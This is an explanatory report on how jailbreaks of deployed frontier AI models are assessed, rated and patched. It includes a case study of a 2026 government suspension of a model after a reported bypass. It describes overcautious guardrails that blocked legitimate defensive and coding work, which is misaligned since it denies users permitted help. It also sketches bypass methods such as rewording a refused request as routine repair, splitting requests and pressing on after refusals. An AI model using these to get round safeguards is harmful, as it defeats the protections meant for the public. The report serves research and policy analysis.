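# How jailbreaks of deployed frontier AI models are assessed, rated and patched

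## What is a jailbreak, and what is it trying to get past?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and obtains output its developer meant to block. Some sources call it a "bypass". Jailbreaks matter most for frontier models, the most capable systems that companies such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI offer. These models write software, answer questions in biology and chemistry and operate other programs for users, and some of these abilities are just as useful to attackers. Developers therefore limit misuse with safeguards, which include training the model to refuse requests, screening requests and answers with automated filters, controlling who gets access, monitoring use and banning accounts.

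Company staff, outside researchers and government institutes test safeguards by attacking them with permission, a practice called red-teaming. They have had no agreed way to rate how serious a successful attack is. This had consequences in June 2026, when the US government responded to one reported jailbreak with an order that left Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 unavailable for nearly three weeks, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

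Whether an answer counts as a jailbreak depends on what the developer meant to block, so a strange or embarrassing answer is not automatically one. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that Microsoft's security researchers define a jailbreak as a technique that makes safeguards fail, with consequences that depend on what those safeguards were meant to prevent. Anthropic treats tricks that reveal a model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation starts) as out of scope because the company publishes those instructions.

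In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the person typing the prompt, whereas in a prompt injection, the attacker hides malicious instructions in content that an AI system processes, such as a web page. Usage varies, and 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* treats the two terms as synonyms. A conventional software flaw is a mistake in code that a programmer can find and correct, but a jailbreak can succeed even when all the code runs as intended.

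A jailbreak exploits the tension between training a model to follow instructions and training it to refuse some of them. No set of training examples covers every way of framing a request, so attackers recast a request as fiction or professional work, disguise its wording, or build up to it over a long conversation.

### One request, from login to log file

Suppose a user asks Fable 5 to turn a known software vulnerability into a working exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. Professional security testers do this routinely, but Anthropic intends to block it on Fable 5 until the company can better limit access to people it can trust.

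The first checks concern the account. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, lists location screening, identity verification and staged release to vetted groups. Most of these layers also protect against cyber misuse. A user with a virtual private network can get past location screening, and sanctions lists only roughly match the real threats.

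The input classifier comes next. A classifier is a smaller automated system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classes as harmful. It can miss a request that the user has disguised, split into innocent-looking steps or spread over several accounts. In practice the stages overlap. In the design in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a probe that needs little compute first screens all traffic by checking the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Suspicious exchanges go on to a stronger classifier that checks both sides of the conversation. The whole system adds about 1% to the compute used.

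If the request passes, the next obstacle is the model's own refusal training, in which the developer showed it examples of declining such requests and rewarded it for doing so. The Frontier Model Forum points out that this training changes how the model responds, not what it can do. An unusual prompt may therefore still reach the capability, and anyone who can train the model further may be able to undo the refusals. Ordinary safety tests tend to overstate the protection this training gives. The benchmarking consortium MLCommons tested 39 models, and all scored worse under jailbreak attack than in its standard safety rating.

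An output classifier then checks the answer, which helps when the request looked innocent but the answer looks harmful. It is poorly suited to catching an answer that is harmful only when combined with others given days earlier.

When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system tells the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, so honest users still get some help. This protects against misuse only to the extent that Opus 4.8 is weaker at the requested task. Testers also have to check which model wrote an answer before counting it as a success against Fable 5.

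Monitoring is the last layer of defense. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks and act on them. Patterns over days can reveal a request that was split into pieces and got through every earlier layer. But the attacker may already have the answer by then, and it is hard to define a suspicious pattern without invading privacy or flagging legitimate researchers.

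Developers call this stacking of imperfect layers defence in depth, and its value depends on the layers failing independently. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests (an invented figure). If their misses are unrelated, one harmful request in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) gets through all three. If all three miss the same requests, one in ten gets through. Real systems presumably fall somewhere in between, and a good attacker looks for a disguise that fools every layer.

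### A model is not a deployment

Refusal training is the only one of the layers above that sits inside the model. The Frontier Model Forum separates model-level safeguards, which change the model's parameters, from system-level ones, which operate outside the model. A tester who attacks Fable 5 through a public account is testing both kinds of safeguard together.

Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. A reader can therefore learn almost nothing about Mythos 5 from a block rate for Fable 5 (the share of a stated set of attempts that the safeguards stop).

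The same model can also be well protected on one platform and poorly protected on another, because a cloud service or a customer's product may run it with different filters or weaker account checks. The extreme case is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run with no outside filters. The consequences of a jailbreak depend on the deployment too. A jailbroken chatbot produces text, while an agent with access to a company's databases may act on them. So a report that someone jailbroke a model is incomplete unless it specifies the deployment, the safeguards that were switched on, and the date.

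### Scores, thresholds and the safety margin

A trained classifier typically produces a score, which can be read as its estimate of the probability that a piece of text is harmful. The score alone decides nothing. The developer picks a threshold *t*, and the system blocks every request whose score *s* is at or above it. Two error rates follow:

- the miss rate, P(*s* < *t* | harmful), the share of harmful requests that get through;
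- the false positive rate, P(*s* ≥ *t* | harmless), the share of harmless requests that the system blocks.

Lowering *t* can only reduce the first and increase the second, and raising it does the reverse. To improve both at once, the developer needs a classifier whose scores for harmful and harmless requests lie further apart.

An invented example shows why this tradeoff is uncomfortable. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful. At a threshold of 0.8, the classifier stops 80 of those and also blocks 500 harmless requests. At 0.5, it stops 95 and blocks 3,000 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold therefore stops 15 more harmful requests but frustrates users by blocking 2,500 more harmless ones, about 167 for each additional harmful request stopped. Even at 0.8, 500 of the 580 blocked requests are harmless, because harmless requests are so much more common.

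BGR's *Anthropic Dares You To Try To Jailbreak Claude AI* reported in February 2025 that the first version of Anthropic's classifiers refused too many harmless questions and used too much computing power. A later version rejected 95% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts and refused only 0.38% more harmless prompts than an unprotected model did. Without the classifiers, Kumari notes, 86% of the attacks had succeeded. The improvement came from a better classifier and not just a stricter threshold, but the result applies only to that set of prompts, and attackers can write others.

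Developers can also choose to err on one side. A safety margin is a band of probably harmless requests that a developer blocks on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

- *Prohibited use*, such as writing ransomware. The classifiers should block all of it.
- *High-risk dual use*, such as developing exploits, which serves attackers and professional testers alike. Anthropic aims to block this too, for now.
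- *Low-risk dual use*, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction, and most of the safety margin lies here.
- *Benign use*, such as debugging or installing patches. Any blocks here are likely to be false positives.

Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 larger than in any earlier launch. It expected complaints, and many users did complain that the safeguards were too broad. The boundary can also move back. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a later change after which the biology classifier triggers on many fewer benign requests.

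Finding a vulnerability counts as high-risk if other widely available models could not easily find it, and low-risk otherwise. This line is hard to apply because the text of a request often doesn't show what other models can find or how well hidden the flaw is. A margin makes sense partly because the classifier often lacks this information.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

How much a jailbreak matters depends on how far past the boundary it reaches. For example, a newspaper might forbid its puzzle chatbot from revealing answers to this week's crosswords and, to be safe, also block general questions about how crossword clues work.

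A *minor* jailbreak elicits only material in the safety margin. For example, a reader finds a phrasing that gets the chatbot to explain what an anagram clue is. The filter has technically failed, but the chatbot hasn't revealed any answers.

A *narrow* jailbreak unblocks one specific harmful behaviour and doesn't work for others. Anthropic typically rates these jailbreaks low to moderate in severity, because their narrowness limits what an attacker can do.

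A *universal* jailbreak can be reused to unblock most of the harmful requests in a domain. A third reader writes an introduction that gets the answer to any question in the week's puzzles when pasted in front of it.

Testers care most about universal jailbreaks because serious misuse usually takes many steps. Xander Davies leads such testing at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests frontier models and their safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information, rather than a single toxic remark.

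Testers use different thresholds for how widely a jailbreak must work to be called universal, so two headlines about universal jailbreaks may describe different things. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) call a jailbreak universal when it succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one domain. Anthropic's prize contest of early 2025 required answers to all ten of its forbidden questions. A technique that got eight out of ten would meet FAR.AI's threshold but not Anthropic's. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Frontier Model Forum's later rating framework doesn't use percentages and gives its top score for scope to a jailbreak that works across at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack without redesign.

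The minor category invites more suspicion because the developer sets its boundary. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it considered every jailbreak reported up to then minor. The trade outlet Techzine, in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, agreed about the jailbreak behind the suspension but admitted knowing very little about the specifics. Anthropic may well be right, but when a company grades reports about its own product against its own boundary, someone else needs to check the results.

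### Why nobody promises full robustness

Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. In its statement on the suspension, the company was a little more guarded, saying it suspected that no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance and that someone will eventually find universal jailbreaks.

The number of possible attacks is one reason to believe this. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly from public sources, and found that they could be combined into more than 100 million distinct variants even under restrictive rules. No developer can test all of those against every harmful request, and the 67 building blocks were only a sample of known techniques.

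A model's output also varies from one run to the next, so a prompt that fails once may work when repeated. If a prompt succeeds 1% of the time and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Account bans and monitoring help by limiting how many tries an attacker gets.

Davies (2025) reported that UK AISI had jailbroken every frontier system it tested by December 2025, although the time needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. He attributed the increase to engineering effort and found only a weak correlation between a model's general capability and its resistance to jailbreaks. In The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who runs the security company Gray Swan AI, said that guardrails will likely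 remain a challenge for some time.

The best evidence on the other side comes from July 2026, when Timm and colleagues ran 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided jailbreaks against four models and found no universal one for Fable 5 or for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But they left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, and FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), warned that the result did not certify the models as safe. The warning was justified, because AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that drew cyberattack assistance from GPT-5.6 Sol. None of this proves that full robustness is unattainable, but it does suggest that Anthropic's stated aim is the realistic one, to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce and to catch the ones that succeed.

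Repairs are uncertain for related reasons. A programmer can often fix a conventional flaw by changing the faulty line, then run the input that caused the trouble to confirm that it no longer does, though such fixes are sometimes incomplete. A model has no faulty line to change because its behaviour comes from a vast number of parameters acting together. The developer therefore usually retrains a classifier on examples of the attack and hopes that it generalises to new versions. The classifier may generalise too little and miss reworded attacks. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected providers to have patched the exact wording, while the underlying mechanism carries over to a new prompt. A classifier may also flag harmless requests. The one that Anthropic trained to stop the jailbreak behind the June suspension began to flag more of them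 in routine coding and debugging.

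## What happened when a government and a developer had no common measure?

Anthropic retrained that classifier to settle a dispute with the US government over a single report by researchers at Amazon. Officials took the report as evidence of a national security threat, while Anthropic thought it described routine defensive work that several older models could do just as well. Neither side had a scale that the other accepted, so they argued about each other's conduct as much as about the evidence.

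### Eighteen days, or nineteen

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials to share its report, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites press reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter himself. It is unclear whether the White House had asked Amazon to test the model. Amazon would say only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

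The two sides describe Friday, June 12, differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. They also dispute how quickly Anthropic's executives came to the phone.

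The Commerce Department's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, to bar every foreign national from both models. The ban covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m. Nolan notes that the United States had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model in wide public use.

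On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he was satisfied "appropriate safeguards" were in place for "trusted partners", according to a letter that CNBC obtained and IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze* quotes. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it probably returned first because it goes only to organisations the government can vet, whereas anyone can sign up for Fable 5.

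The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on July 1. Some reports give the length of the shutdown as 18 days, counting from the order to its withdrawal, while others give 19, counting until users could log in again. Customers who use the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait for a separate restart, and Anthropic gave no date for it.

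### What the Amazon researchers obtained

Most of what the public knows about the report comes from Anthropic and one outside reader, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic sent her the report privately and asked for her opinion. She later said Anthropic was not paying her, according to a passage from The Atlantic that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes.

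Moussouris writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers started with open-source code that had publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and added new code with flaws they had planted. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model to review the code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. It complied when they reworded the request as ordinary repair work. They then turned its output into scripts that test whether the repairs work, which took several manual steps.

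On June 12 Anthropic mentioned only the discovery of a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On June 30 it added that in one case the model had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. This code may be one of the test scripts Moussouris describes, because a common way to check a repair is to attempt the attack and see whether it fails. Defenders need such scripts, but attackers can also use them against systems that haven't been repaired.

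Anthropic puts exploit development in its high-risk category, so the type of task alone suggests this output was more than a minor slip. Anthropic nevertheless called it a borderline case involving only routine defensive work, a judgement based largely on what other models could do.

### The comparison tests

Anthropic gave the vulnerabilities from the report to less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-source Chinese model, were among those that found the same ones as Fable 5. The company then checked the one exploit demonstration, and every model it tried could reproduce it:

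- from Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8;
- from OpenAI, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5;
- Kimi K2.7.

Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, so its success suggests that the exploit was easy. If the results are right, a freely downloadable model could supply everything an attacker got from Fable 5 with the Amazon technique.

But Anthropic ran these tests itself, while one of its models was off the market. Its post doesn't give the prompts, the number of tries per model or how much help each model received. Those details matter because a model that finds a flaw once in fifty attempts is much less useful to an attacker than one that finds it every time, and pointing a model at the faulty file makes the task far easier. Outside support is weaker than it looks. More than a hundred security professionals endorsed the claim that other models could do the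 same, but Moussouris, one of them, wrote that her colleagues hadn't yet read the paper. They were presumably relying on their experience with these models and on Anthropic's statements.

More careful testing of the same vulnerabilities would still leave a gap, because Anthropic compared outputs while officials were worried about the technique. Known and planted flaws are a reasonable way to test whether a safeguard fails, but they reveal little about the capabilities it blocks. Perhaps the same rephrasing would also have got Fable 5 to find a subtle flaw that only a Mythos-class model can find. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports a claim close to this from administration officials, that the workaround opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, but gives no evidence for it. Anthropic said the technique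 exposed no capability unique to Mythos. That is a fair summary of the outputs in the report as Anthropic and Moussouris describe them, but it doesn't rule out a worse result on a harder target. A direct test would be to try the technique on Fable 5 with flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't.

### The case for calling it serious

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's case in a post on X on June 13. By his account, a partner trusted by both the company and the government had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks wrote that the government then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once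 Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks reasoned from the model behind the guardrails and paid little attention to the particular output. He argued that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, so a bypass that lets people operate it is almost certainly serious. The Center for AI Safety newsletter *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* is more cautious, saying that if the safeguards are easy to jailbreak, Fable 5 could pose the kind of foreseeable risk that leads governments to intervene in other technologies.

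The argument has some force, because only the safeguards keep Fable 5's users from the full abilities of Mythos 5. It also explains why the government acted against Anthropic alone when rival models could produce the same output. An administration official told Axios that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that later in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its forthcoming GPT-5.6 to approved partners because of its advanced capabilities. That request is consistent with the government worrying mainly about how powerful a model is. But Sacks's conclusion follows only if the bypass reached the dangerous abilities, which is disputed.

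Other officials objected mostly to how Anthropic had behaved. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. Officials also complained that Anthropic had released Fable 5 before the government could set up the clearinghouse planned in a recent executive order, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. People close to Anthropic replied that the company had told the government about the June 9 release several times without hearing an objection, and that it never refused to fix anything.

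The government may have had another reason to act. Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, though it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. Solid evidence of such use would strengthen the case for acting fast, even against a fairly weak technique.

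How much the White House was demanding is also uncertain. Sacks asked for a fix to one jailbreak, but an Axios article that Willison quotes gave two ways out of the dispute. One was a much larger demand, for guardrails that nobody can get around, which the article conceded may be impossible. The other, according to a source familiar with the administration's thinking, was an "attitude fix", after which everyone would feel "safe, secure and happy". A developer can work on fixing one jailbreak, but no known method makes guardrails impossible to get around, and a developer would struggle to tell whether its attitude had changed enough.

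### The case against a recall

Anthropic said on June 12 that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a potential narrow jailbreak. It argued that such a finding should not lead to recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. Every provider's safeguards are vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so applying the same standard across the industry would, in its view, halt essentially all new frontier releases. The company also said that the US government was among the testers who attacked Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

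Anthropic's point about the industry is hard to rebut. UK AISI has broken every system it has tested, so a rule that any jailbreak justifies withdrawal would leave no frontier model on sale. But Anthropic's case also depends on the jailbreak being narrow, and in June that description came from Anthropic itself, whose product was at stake.

On June 14 a group led by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, published an open letter titled "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", according to SC Media. It asked Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but not uniquely so, and that other models had produced working exploits since the previous year. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*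 adds that they thought Fable 5's guardrails were so oversensitive that security workers joked about them on launch day. They also warned that the order took good tools away from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. This argument doesn't depend on the contents of the Amazon report, which few of the signatories can have read.

Moussouris went further than Anthropic and argued that the researchers hadn't bypassed a guardrail at all, because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and a good model ought to help with that. She makes a strong case that the request was legitimate. Her claim that there was no bypass is harder to accept, because Fable 5 refused the first request. Even if that refusal was a mistake, the researchers got around it by rewording the request, and they got much of what they wanted.

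Some critics of the order did not oppose regulation itself. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that export restrictions on frontier models may sometimes be warranted, but only under clear rules and consistent standards. After the controls ended, Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, called the episode an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*.

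### What Anthropic claimed for the fix

On June 30 Anthropic wrote that the new classifier blocks the specific technique from the Amazon report "in over 99% of cases". It added that the model may occasionally still give some information, but too little to help an attacker.

The claim is a narrow one. It covers one technique, so it gives no block rate for jailbreaks in general or for harmful cyber requests in general. Anthropic's post also leaves out most of what a reader would need to check it:

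- how many attempts the company made;
- how many rewordings of the technique and how many pieces of code it tried;
- who or what judged whether an answer counted as blocked, and who decided that the leftover answers were too vague to be useful;
- how often the old safeguards had stopped the same technique.

Without the last of these, outsiders cannot tell how much the new classifier helped. CyberScoop reported the figure as "99.9%", which would mean that at most about one attempt in a thousand gets through, while Anthropic's wording allows almost one in a hundred.

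The strongest outside support for the fix comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. Anthropic says in its post that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong", but it doesn't quote CAISI directly or describe the tests. Read literally, the praise also covers the old safeguards, which were in place when the Commerce Department issued its order. CAISI may well have been judging the system's overall strength, which could be high even if one technique got through. In that case, its opinion wouldn't confirm the 99 percent figure.

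Lutnick's public statement has no technical content. He wrote on X, in a post that Gold quotes, that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". *US Govt Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5* cites a Financial Times report that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after the company committed to finding and addressing security risks proactively. A promise about future conduct seems to have influenced the decision along with the new classifier, and possibly more than the classifier did.

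Moussouris had predicted in June that any attempt to remove the behaviour would only make the model worse for defence. Anthropic's figures suggest that a classifier can block the technique, but the company admits that its new classifier flags more harmless coding work, which bears out her worry about defensive use. After Fable 5 returned, she still complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders.

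### Three decisions with no agreed basis

Officials and Anthropic had to decide whether the Amazon finding was a jailbreak. It was one if the test is whether a user got an answer that the safeguards had refused. But the test could instead be whether the safeguards failed at their purpose of keeping dangerous help from attackers, and the published evidence doesn't show such a failure. In its June 30 post, Anthropic calls the finding a "reported bypass" at one point but also counts it among the minor jailbreaks of Fable 5. Techzine thought the company was swapping "jailbreak" for a softer word.

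The government and Anthropic also had to decide how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic asked what an attacker gained over other available tools and concluded that the jailbreak added nothing. Sacks focused on what the guardrails were holding back, which he considered a cyberweapon. Both questions are sensible, but an official who asked only one could judge the same report either trivial or extremely serious, depending on the question. Anthropic afterwards began drafting a shared severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

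The hardest question to settle was what would count as fixed. Sacks said the controls should end once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. But a classifier stops a technique some percentage of the time, and his request, as reported, didn't specify a percentage, whether the patch had to hold against reworded versions, or who would check. Anthropic reported stopping the technique over 99% of the time, and the department lifted the controls. Neither side has said publicly whether 95% would have been enough.

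## When does an answer count as a successful jailbreak?

An attack success rate is the share of attempts judged to have obtained the harmful output, so a figure like 95% or 99% depends on what the grader counts as success. The grader has to decide whether the developer meant to forbid the requested help, whether the answer provided it, and whether that help was correct and useful. Suppose a reader tricks a newspaper's crossword chatbot into revealing the answer to 7 across, but the chatbot gives the wrong word. The safeguard failed, but the reader still doesn't have the correct answer. Some graders would count this as a success and others wouldn't, yet both could report their results as attack success rates.

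### What did the developer forbid?

For cyber tasks, Anthropic answers this with a fairly detailed list of examples for its four classes of use. These are two more from each, with the company's reasoning:

| Class | Examples | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Software that wipes a victim's data; sabotage of power or water systems | Attackers gain far more than defenders |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking out of a virtual machine; spreading from one compromised computer to others | Professional testers do the same things with permission |
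| Low-risk dual use | Dark web research; testing encryption protocols | The work tends towards defence |
| Benign use | Analysing security logs; taking malware apart to see how it works | Little or no chance of abuse |

A grader who has only the transcript will struggle with some of these distinctions. Taking malware apart is benign and debugging it is prohibited, but both requests may include the same malicious code. In the high-risk class, legitimate and harmful work differ mainly in who is doing it and with whose permission, which the text of an answer doesn't show. Anthropic also concedes that defenders regularly use some of what is in the prohibited class, such as methods of evading detection, and it may move items in or out of that class. The cyber classifiers don't cover scams that involve no malware, so a prompt that gets Fable 5 to draft a fraudulent letter is not a cyber jailbreak,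 though it may have got past some other safeguard.

The class assigned to finding vulnerabilities depends on what other widely available models can find. Anthropic argues that defenders gain more than attackers when flaws are discovered, so blocking Fable 5 from finding flaws that rival models can find would mostly hurt defenders. The class assigned to writing exploits doesn't depend on what other models can do, so Haiku 4.5's success with the exploit in the Amazon report doesn't settle whether Anthropic's rules forbade Fable 5's output.

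Under Anthropic's rule for vulnerabilities, whether an answer counts as a successful jailbreak depends partly on which models other companies have released. Suppose that in August a tester gets past Fable 5's safeguards and obtains a kind of flaw that no other model can find. That counts as a success. If a rival releases a model in September that finds such flaws easily, the same prompt and answer then fall into the low-risk class, although Fable 5 hasn't changed. Anthropic accepts this consequence in its draft severity scale, which uses the real flaw Log4Shell as an example. A jailbreak that led a model to Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same behaviour would score zero for capability gain today because every scanner detects the flaw.

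A moving boundary is defensible because the harm a jailbreak does depends on what the attacker could have got elsewhere. But it makes success rates hard to compare over time unless testers recheck their findings against current rival models. Anthropic also words the rule in several ways. In one place it wants to block flaws that other widely available models can't easily find, in another those they can't find at all, and in a third it worries about types of flaw that "no other model can identify". If a rival model finds a flaw once in fifty tries, whether the flaw should be blocked depends on which wording is used. Anthropic also doesn't explain whether a rival model counts if its own safeguards would refuse the request. If one developer released a strong model with weak safeguards, everyone following the rule would try to block less.

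### The claim that Anthropic rejected

Shortly after Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, Pliny the Liberator, a hacker known for jailbreaks, announced on X that they had "liberated" the model. Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives, along with what was allegedly the system prompt. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek (*Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*) that this was not a jailbreak. The spokesperson said a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like developing bioweapons or mounting a sophisticated cyberattack.

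Anthropic said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5. They may have come from Opus 4.8, the fallback model. Anthropic said the others contained only general information that was already public. It added that Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, a technique that works on nearly all language models and leaves the separate classifiers running.

Which model wrote the answers is a question of fact, and if Anthropic is right, those examples don't support the jailbreak claim. The rest of the dispute is mostly about definitions. According to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*, security researchers often count any method that obtains output the model was designed to restrict, even if it works inconsistently. By that definition, getting an answer after a refusal may well be enough, since refusal training is also a safeguard.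 The outlet also claims that vendors reserve the word "jailbreak" for a complete and reliable bypass of every filter, which is stricter than what Anthropic told SecurityWeek.

Anthropic, too, uses the term "jailbreak" inconsistently. Under its spokesperson's test, intrusions into the safety margin aren't jailbreaks, but three weeks later the company was calling them "minor" jailbreaks. If Anthropic described the answers accurately, it is probably right that Pliny did no harm, but outsiders can't check because neither side published a full record. The classifiers didn't flag the answers, which could mean either that the answers were harmless or that the classifiers missed something.

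Academic tests can treat questions as forbidden when no developer forbids them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined 160 prompts that an earlier study had written to violate AI companies' usage policies. In that earlier study, models had answered between 31% and 52% of the prompts without a jailbreak. Some prompts just asked for tips on adult dating apps or asked how adult websites charge for subscriptions. The paper judged that answering one of the ten prompts about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. It judged seven others borderline and two clearly fine. A jailbreak tested on such a set gets credit for answers the model would have given anyway.

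### Did the answer supply it?

The simplest way to grade an answer is by keyword. A program searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that" and counts any answer without them as a success, or it searches for forbidden words. Jiang, Li and colleagues note in *SceneJailEval* that this is fast but misses many jailbreaks, because harmful meaning often doesn't depend on particular words. Keyword grading can miss an answer that opens with an apology and then supplies everything requested, and it can count an answer as a success when it begins "Of course!" but contains nothing useful.

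A text classifier trained on labelled answers does better, but Jiang and colleagues warn that it depends on the quality of its training data and performs poorly on unfamiliar material. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a classifier that counted blank answers, which contained only a technical marker, as successful attacks until its developers filtered those answers out.

Many researchers now use a model judge, a language model that reads the request and the answer and grades the answer according to written instructions. Those instructions strongly affect which answers count as successful jailbreaks. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes strict instructions under which an answer counts only if it contains explicit malicious content that meaningfully advances the harm. An answer that agrees to help but then provides nothing is a failed attack by this standard,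 though it would count as a success if the judge were told only to look for compliance.

A rubric breaks the judgement into several scores, which a person or a model judge can assign. StrongREJECT has scores for how clearly the answer refuses, how specific it is and how credible it is. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses two scores, Legitimization and Enablement, which presumably measure whether an answer endorses a harmful aim and whether it helps to achieve it. A clear refusal scores zero on both, but an answer that opens with a refusal can still score high if harmful help follows.

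Jiang and colleagues object that most rubrics apply the same criteria to every kind of harm. Accuracy matters a great deal for instructions to commit a violent crime but hardly at all for hate speech. Their tool first sorts the exchange into one of 14 scenarios, then applies the criteria that fit. On a test set they built themselves, they report an F1 score of 0.917, a measure that penalises both missed jailbreaks and false alarms, and a 6% improvement over the best earlier method. On another group's data, the improvement was 3%.

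A rubric also leaves room for interpretation. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) found that rulings made after labelling on how to read the rubric raised the measured share of non-refusals by 16.3 percentage points.

### Answers that help a little on purpose

Sorting answers into refusals and compliance made some sense when developers trained models to do one or the other. In August 2025 OpenAI described a different approach, which it had used for GPT-5, in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025). To show why the company wanted to change, the paper compares how its older o3 model responded to two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. The model answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the more suspicious-sounding one outright. It was reacting to the user's apparent intent, though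 the information would have been just as dangerous either way.

OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 to judge its own output. The model can answer fully, refuse and suggest alternatives, or give a safe completion, which is general guidance without the operational detail that would make it dangerous. During training, each answer to a safety-related prompt earns a reward

*r* = *h* × *s*,

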